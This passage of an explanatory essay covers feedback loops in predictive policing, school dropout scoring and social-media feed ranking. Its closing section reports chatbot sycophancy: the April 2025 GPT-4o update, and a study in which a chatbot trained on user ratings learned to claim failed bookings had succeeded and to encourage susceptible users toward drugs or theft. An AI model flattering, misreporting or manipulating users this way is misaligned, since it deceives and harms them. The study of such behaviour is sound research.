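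Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn contains balls labelled A or B. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to that district. If she discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same label. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

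Even if both districts have the same crime rate, and so should get equal patrols, the long-run split in the model is random. This happens because the department learns nothing about crime in the district that the officer did not visit. If the model starts with one ball for each district, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. District B has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. If B's current share of the balls is x, the next ball added will be for B with probability

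0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)].

This is greater than x for every x between 0 and 1. It is 52.4% when the balls are evenly split and 90.8% when B has 90% of them. Each extra patrol in B produces more records of crime there, and these bring more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%, where the patrols produce only records that support sending them to B again.

The proof does not establish how long this takes. If the balls accumulated at their average rates, starting with one for each district, B would need about 31 billion recorded crimes before it received nine patrols in ten. Luck in the first few draws would matter far more than this drift, which is faster when crime rates differ more or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and removed each ball with a 1% probability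 after every round. The model eventually sent every patrol to the district with more drug use, which should have received 56.7% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both accurately reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives district B 53.6% of the patrols, only slightly more than its 52.4% share of the crime. The danger therefore depends heavily on the data. A system that learns from drug arrests is much more exposed to the loop than one that learns from burglaries reported by victims.

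To correct the forecasts, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of discovered crimes before they reach the software. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department keeps each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%. Patrols reach A nine times as often, but each record from A is a ninth as likely to be kept, so the remaining records reflect the true crime rates. In simulations with PredPol, this kept the forecasts close to the correct split without changing the software. It would not correct for officers who overlook crimes by some people and record the same crimes by others.

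### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, ran a randomised trial to look for racial bias in practice. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps marked with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. Officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

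The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and the total number of arrests in each division did not rise significantly. But inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
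|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The algorithm's boxes also had far more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. On this evidence, the software moved arrests to places with more crime but did not make officers there more likely to make an arrest for a given crime.

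The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it could not show whether both produced biased arrests. It was also too small to rule out a modest difference. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a gap that chance could easily produce.

More importantly, the trial did not test the runaway loop. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and thefts, not arrests. The maps also alternated from day to day, so any slow effect of the algorithm's patrols would have influenced the data both for days with its maps and for days without them. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified for systems that use arrests or personal information.

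Chicago's Strategic Subjects List was closer to that description, because it scored people instead of places. Matias and Wright (2022) explain in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that the software prioritised people who had more contact with the police, and that officers who followed its recommendations created more contact. The city put Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez on a police list after a drive-by shooting injured him. Immigration agents later detained him at home, although he had no criminal record and did not know he was on the list.

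Police have since abandoned the best-known systems. Chicago had stopped using its list by early 2020. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol that April, citing the cost. Two months later, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, took on some of Geolitica's staff and technology and has continued to sell software for directing patrols. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend, but it does not ban forecasts about places. The urn model does not include budgets, critics or legislators, so nothing in it can interrupt the loop.

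### An accurate score with no clear effect

In Wisconsin, a score predicting which pupils would drop out was accurate and widely used but had no clear effect on whether they did. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate that risk. Schools received a list twice a year with each pupil marked green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

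*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) examined nearly a decade of data on a prediction system. The system's predictions were highly accurate. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the study could not rule out that it had no positive effect.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on the predictions and kept no systematic record of what schools did. The lack of guidance may be one reason the predictions had no clear effect, but without records, researchers cannot easily tell whether teachers ignored the warnings or gave help that did not work.

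Another reason is that the individual scores added little to what people could know about a school. Suppose 40% of pupils drop out of one school and 5% out of another. Offering help to 100 pupils chosen at random would reach about 40 future dropouts in the first school and about 5 in the second. Individual scores are useful only if they can distinguish future dropouts from their classmates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that, because Wisconsin is so segregated, school or district data predict dropout just as reliably and are more useful for improving graduation. According to the 2025 version of the Wisconsin study, this holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists.

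The Wisconsin study is evidence against the idea that any accurate score will greatly change the people it measures. A law school that fell in the rankings lost applicants, so its dean had to respond, but a red mark beside a pupil's name did not bring a school any money or staff. The study does not rule out other effects, such as teachers expecting less of the pupils marked red.

### Algorithms compared with bureaucracy

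Governments were sorting people into categories long before they had computers. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) ask what changes when algorithms take over some of this work. They build on the political scientist James Scott, who used "high modernism" to describe states' efforts to make society "legible" by reducing it to standard categories. For example, officials made people adopt surnames so the state could tax them, and rebuilt the streets of Paris partly to make the city easier to control.

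In this comparison, bureaucracies and algorithms both classify people and act on the classifications. A bureaucracy uses a few broad categories that people recognise, such as "married" or "Irish", while an algorithm can use thousands of narrow ones and keep revising them as people react. Netflix, for instance, sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities". Algorithms also resemble markets, because they adjust to what people do and make people compete for rank.

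Farrell and Fourcade think the most important difference is in the feedback. People who know how an institution has classified them can accept the label, dispute it or organise against it, and the institution may then change its categories. Hacking's looping effect depends partly on this kind of awareness. With an algorithm, people's behaviour changes the categories without their knowledge. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) makes a related point about systems that use people as components. Workers on an assembly line know they are following instructions, while YouTube's users produce information about videos by watching them.

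American lending illustrates the change. Until the 1970s lenders openly used traits such as sex and race, and many refused loans in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Anyone could see redlining on a map, and everyone in the neighbourhood had the same grievance. After the law banned open discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores. Later models used even weaker signals, such as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. Racial disparities could persist, but rejected applicants found it harder to learn what they had in common.

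The comparison explains why some loops are hard to challenge, but people cannot always escape a loop they can see. Every law-school dean could see the rankings and many disliked them, yet their schools kept adapting to them. Farrell and Fourcade also acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints from the people they classified, particularly those from marginalised groups.

Their account supports the strong claim less than it may seem to. Credit scoring spread after a change in the law, and they, like Hildebrandt, trace platforms' objective functions to the companies' business priorities. An objective can apply an owner's priorities to millions of decisions without being the original cause of the resulting arrangements.

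### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have begun to argue publicly about a measure that is changing their field. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

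For most of the history of mathematics, solving famous problems was a good proxy for advancing understanding, because whoever solved one usually had to develop new ideas and could explain them. An AI system can produce a proof that a computer verifies before any person understands why it works. The proxy can then improve without the goal improving, as happened in the school once it had used up its spare teaching hours.

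By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Universities use published papers to decide whom to hire and promote, so a tool that makes papers easier to produce could affect careers.

The share of papers that disclose AI use shows how widely mathematicians use it, but not whether they understand less, because a disclosure might refer to a routine calculation or to the main idea of a proof. The share also doesn't show that the companies' benchmark caused the change, since mathematicians would have reasons to use a capable tool even if nobody had aimed it at famous problems.

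The opposing view is that a solution gives people something to understand. Once a proof exists, mathematicians can work out why it works and look for a simpler one. They can also use the theorem before anyone has simplified its proof, for example to settle other questions that depend on it.

This is most likely to happen with famous problems, which attract many experts. A proof of an obscure result may go unexplained for much longer, especially if universities give more credit for proving new theorems than for explaining existing ones.

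## What have experiments on social media feeds found?

Experiments on social media feeds have provided some of the most direct tests of the three claims. Researchers change the posts that some users see, leave other users' feeds alone, and compare the two groups weeks later. They can't do the same with law school rankings, because nobody can randomly assign some schools to be ranked and others not.

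### From predictions to a ranking

Feeds used to show the latest posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most now rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded activity such as likes, replies and time spent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe how Twitter did this in April 2023, shortly before it became X. For each post, the system predicted whether the user would engage in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. A ranking of this kind gives each post a score,

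score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀,

where each p is the predicted chance of one kind of engagement and each w is the weight the company gives it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has weighted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, and a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. If she has a 3% chance of liking a politician's insult and a 2% chance of replying, the insult scores 0.03 + 0.54 = 0.57. The insult ranks above the photo, although she is more than three times as likely to like the photo.

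The system learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. If a reply counted only as much as a like, the photo would score higher, at 0.105 to 0.05.

Companies use engagement as their proxy largely because it "is easy to measure", as Epstein told Stanford University (2026). Many platforms also ask users how interested they are in a post and use the answers in ranking. But Milli and colleagues note that these answers are much rarer than clicks, so engagement still dominates.

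### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. People who follow angry accounts will see anger in any feed, so comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom each person follows.

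The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also expressed more political hostility, whether towards the reader's opponents or the reader's own side, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their opponents.

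The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like these. Overall, users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the feed that kept them there longer showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

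Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about 20 tweets for each user by what the user said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and in this case it favoured hearing from their own side.

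There were few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform with a larger supply might do better. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose how heavily to weight values such as tradition or tolerance. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed greatly from engagement-driven ones.

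The Twitter audit is good evidence of what one algorithm selected at one time. It measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, so it cannot show that anyone changed for longer than that.

### The study behind the "ragebait" reports

The paper by Epstein and colleagues provides more limited evidence than the headlines about it suggest. In August 2026, several news outlets drew on the paper to report that X feeds its users posts that make them angry, including Gault (2026) in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

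In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts those people followed. The researchers worked out which values made X's algorithm more likely to promote a post. They compared rankings of values using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

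Users' own values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans, so the evidence is stronger for a difference between the parties than for a mismatch among all users.

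Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they often replied in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's algorithm weights them heavily. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore see more of them, argue again, and see still more.

This would be a clear example of the directional claim, but the study observed users without changing their feeds, and the researchers say that the loop still needs a causal test. The data on individual behaviour are also thin, with 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies. The difference between the parties could arise without any loop, because a feed that promoted the same values to everyone would suit one party better than the other. The study also measured conflicts between values,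 and a post can conflict with someone's values without being written to enrage them.

X may have changed since then. According to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, X's former head of product said recommendations of such posts had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level.

### Switching the algorithm off

To find out whether ranking changes people, researchers have to assign feeds at random. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta. The researchers moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm.

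People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation did not change significantly. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

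This result counts against the simplest story about feeds, in which ranking by engagement makes people hostile and removing it calms them down. Critics have offered several reasons why it may not settle the matter:

- Most people have fairly stable attitudes on subjects they consider important. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that temporarily changing one source of information, while all the others stay the same, often has no measurable effect.
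- Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the study did not take these into account. The comparison group may therefore have had an unusually restrained algorithm for part of the time, though this objection mainly concerns exposure to misinformation.
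- By autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined very large groups, whose posts would have filled a chronological feed as well. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports this objection from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021.

Haugen's point implies that a feed's algorithm can change people in ways that last after it is switched off. To test that, researchers also need to switch the algorithm on for people who have been without it.

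### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments at once in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users, 76% of whom had been using the algorithm, and paid each to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

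| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on used X more and moved towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events combined. People who switched it off did not change significantly on any of these measures, although about three times as many people took part in that side of the experiment. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

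One possible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow activists whose posts they saw. Those activists' posts then appeared in the users' chronological feeds too, so switching the algorithm off did not remove them.

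Gauthier and colleagues checked this by working out the chronological feed each person would have seen at the end of the experiment. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had kept the chronological setting throughout.

This may reconcile the two studies. Nearly everyone in the Facebook and Instagram experiment would have spent years building a network of friends, pages and groups with the algorithm's help, and switching it off for three months left those connections in place. The null result may therefore reflect the effect of removing the algorithm from people it had already influenced, which could be close to zero even if the original influence was large.

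On X, the same chronological rule produced different feeds depending on what the user had seen in earlier weeks. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out this dependence on the past.

This explanation warrants caution. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who actively choose a feed may also react differently to a new one in ways that nobody measured. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The experiment also took place on a platform people use for politics, so the same switch might have much less effect on Instagram.

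Random assignment makes this strong evidence for the weak claim, but its implications for the directional claim are less clear. The objective rewards engagement, and engagement did rise, but a formula made of likes and replies has no term for conservative politics. The rightward shift may have been a by-product of what happened to attract engagement on X in 2023.

It might instead reflect the wishes of X's owner, Elon Musk, who publicly endorsed Trump a year later. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk's purchase. A tilt that persists under different owners gives the strong claim some support, though the evidence would be better if researchers knew that the objective had stayed the same.

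### Changing what the algorithm promotes

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only users' exposure to hostile political content on X, whereas switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed and had a language model check posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile political content, such as support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of them. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

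The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of observation and a week of altered feeds, they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing 91% fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing 23% more lowered it by 2.5 degrees.

A small increase in hostile posts had as large an estimated effect as removing nearly all of them, but both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. The added posts also differed from the ones the extension removed, because they came from other participants' feeds and took the reader's own side. Piccardi and colleagues detected changes in anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but these had gone by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

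Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that X's own algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. The results probably differ because Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed much more. They removed nearly all of one kind of post, while switching on X's algorithm raised the share of political posts from about 47% to 50%.

The researchers also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent when people saw fewer hostile posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This counts against the idea that engagement ranking must favour hostility. Ranking might instead promote political posts in general, including hostile ones. But the study could have missed a modest difference. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group,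 and the researchers could not distinguish that gap from chance.

### Five rankings over six months

A week is a short time to change people's attitudes to a political party. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a longer test, run on Facebook, Reddit and X at once from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings. Some of these rankings used "bridging", which favours content that people can value even if they usually disagree with each other.

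| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
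| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarisation, time spent and users' experience of the platforms. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Trust in other people, which was not among the ten, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

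Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, but time on X rose by 19 seconds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team say in their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they do not know why. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking does not necessarily maximise the time people spend there.

Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that political news can be unpleasant to read, and that their rankings may have removed posts that users valued. If so, lower polarisation is also an incomplete proxy.

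### How large are these effects?

These effects are small. If polarisation follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The conservative shift on X, at 0.12 standard deviations, would move someone from the 50th to about the 55th.

Stray and colleagues also compare their result with the growth in the gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Their rankings reduced the gap by 1.5 degrees, equal to two and a half years' growth. This comparison is correct but makes the result sound larger, since the rankings reversed about 6% of the 24 degrees of growth over the four decades.

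They also compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 1.5 degrees includes people cooling towards their own party, while the 2.1 degrees measures only warmth towards the other party. On the measure Piccardi and colleagues used, the longer experiment would have found an effect smaller than 1.5 degrees.

Some of the results could also be due to chance. Even if the rankings had no effect, a study testing ten outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.5 false positives on average. The estimates for all five rankings pointed towards lower polarisation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But this agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group.

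A small effect can still matter if it reaches everybody and lasts. Other methods, such as showing people a video, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect may fade and somebody has to repeat the treatment for each person. A platform can leave a new ranking on indefinitely. The effect may also be larger than the experiment suggests, because the browser extensions worked only on computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

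On current evidence, changing one person's feed for weeks or months slightly alters some political attitudes and leaves most other outcomes unchanged. That is enough to support the weak claim, but it is little evidence that feeds alone explain how divided Americans have become.

### What ranking teaches the people who post

All of these experiments changed what people read. Feeds also reward people for what they write, and Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this effect deserves separate study. Ranking by engagement gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn which messages those are, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. This could do serious harm even though results on whether feeds persuade their readers are mixed. His article is a commentary and presents no new data.

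The best-known example is Facebook's January 2018 change to its ranking, which the company said was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between people instead of passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), by Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, described the new weights using documents Haugen had disclosed. A like earned one point, a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

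Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed their messages in response to its new algorithm. Staff at one Polish party estimated that it had caused their posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. The algorithm's objective rewarded comments, and attacks attracted comments, so the party wrote more attacks. If the estimate is right, this is a nearly pure example of the directional claim.

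The estimate also comes from people with a reason to blame somebody else for their own negativity. Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, so there was no comparison group. Polish politics was also becoming more bitter for other reasons at the same time.

The evidence that individuals learn in this way is better. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual. In two experiments with 240 people, the researchers controlled the feedback on an imitation of Twitter, and participants learned to choose outraged posts when these received more approval.

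In these studies the rewards were other people's likes and shares, not an algorithm's score. But an algorithm that shows outraged posts to more people will usually bring them more likes, so it can further encourage people to express outrage. Likes and shares had less effect on people in politically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage anyway.

### Why experiments on single users miss this

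Suppose a politician's angry posts get 500 replies each and her calm ones get 200. A new ranking would reverse those figures, and researchers test it on a random 1% of her readers. Her angry posts now get 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 200 = 497 replies and her calm ones get 203, so she has no reason to write differently. If the whole platform adopted the new ranking, her angry posts would get 200 replies and her calm ones 500, and she would have a strong reason to change.

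The experiment's readers and its control group also choose from the same posts, all written by people who were responding to the old ranking. To write this down, let Y(r, s) be the average outcome for readers, such as their polarisation, under ranking r with a supply of posts s. The effect of changing the ranking for everyone is

Y(new, s_new) − Y(old, s_old) = [Y(new, s_old) − Y(old, s_old)] + [Y(new, s_new) − Y(new, s_old)].

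An experiment on individual users measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of changes in what writers do, and such an experiment holds it at zero no matter how many readers it recruits, unless they make up a large part of some writer's audience. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the Facebook and Instagram study, and it applies equally to the experiments with new rankings.

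Researchers disagree about how much the second bracket matters. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks the influence of audience feedback on content producers is by far the largest effect of social media, though he bases this on his own model of supply and demand. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to write more constructively if rankings reward it. But some would probably learn to include the compassionate phrases that a bridging classifier detects and keep attacking their opponents, just as applicants in the earlier college example chose coaching over study.

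A platform could measure how a new ranking changes what people post by introducing it in some countries or language communities before others and comparing their posts. Most writers would need to have their audience in only one of these communities.

### Networks without an engagement algorithm

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, question whether ranking is the main cause. They built a small simulated network whose users were language models, each with a profile drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another, but no algorithm learned to predict what would engage them.

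The network still developed three familiar problems. Users mostly followed others who shared their politics, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan users tended to gain more followers and reposts. The proposed explanation is that reposting and following reinforce each other. Users repost emotional, partisan messages, which reach new readers, and some of those readers follow the original posters.

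The researchers then tried six remedies, with modest results. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme content more prominent. Favouring bridging content weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

If real networks behave like this, the strong claim is harder to defend, because similar social arrangements would develop under several different objectives. This would also help explain why the new rankings tested on real people had such small effects.

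The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiments, though. Language models learn partly from real social media posts, many of them written under engagement ranking, so the simulated users may have picked up habits the simulation was meant to exclude. The simulated network also had a simple form of engagement ranking, since posts that users reposted reached more readers. Even if reposting and following are enough to divide a network, an algorithm can add to the effect. X's chronological feed also had reposts and followers, yet users who switched from it to the algorithmic feed still changed their views.

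## Do chatbots trained on approval reshape their users?

A chatbot writes something new for one reader, whereas a feed chooses among posts that other people wrote. The chatbot can fit its reply to what the reader has just said and to what they seem to hope to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 800 million later that year, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

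Many chatbot users want personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI system about relationships. "Sycophancy" is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily.

### Where the proxy enters

Companies start with a base model that has learned to predict text, then train it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among what the company considers when choosing these signals.

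Approval training is the part that relies on human ratings or preferences. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common form, the reward model is also called a preference model. It gives each answer a score, r, so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time, the flattering answer scores about 0.41 higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would give the flattering one about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

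Chatbots are meant to give answers that serve people well, but a rating measures whether an answer pleased the rater at that moment. Someone who asks for help with an angry email can rate the draft at once, but learns only later what effect the email had. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now also train on synthetic data based on written principles, so approval is a central influence on current chatbots but not the only one.

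### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

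A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. The candid answer wins by 0.2 points if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but loses by 0.2 if they make up 30%.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a release.

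This is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without intending to. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The user trial also acted as a second round of approval training, since the company kept the version that users liked. Nobody reported whether the users had changed. The reversal is some evidence against the strong claim, because staff overruled the ratings within days.

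### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what might happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, with other language models playing its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

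In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the tool failed and they could not see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. It learned to do so within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot still learned to encourage the 2%, whom it identified from background details, and treated everyone else properly.

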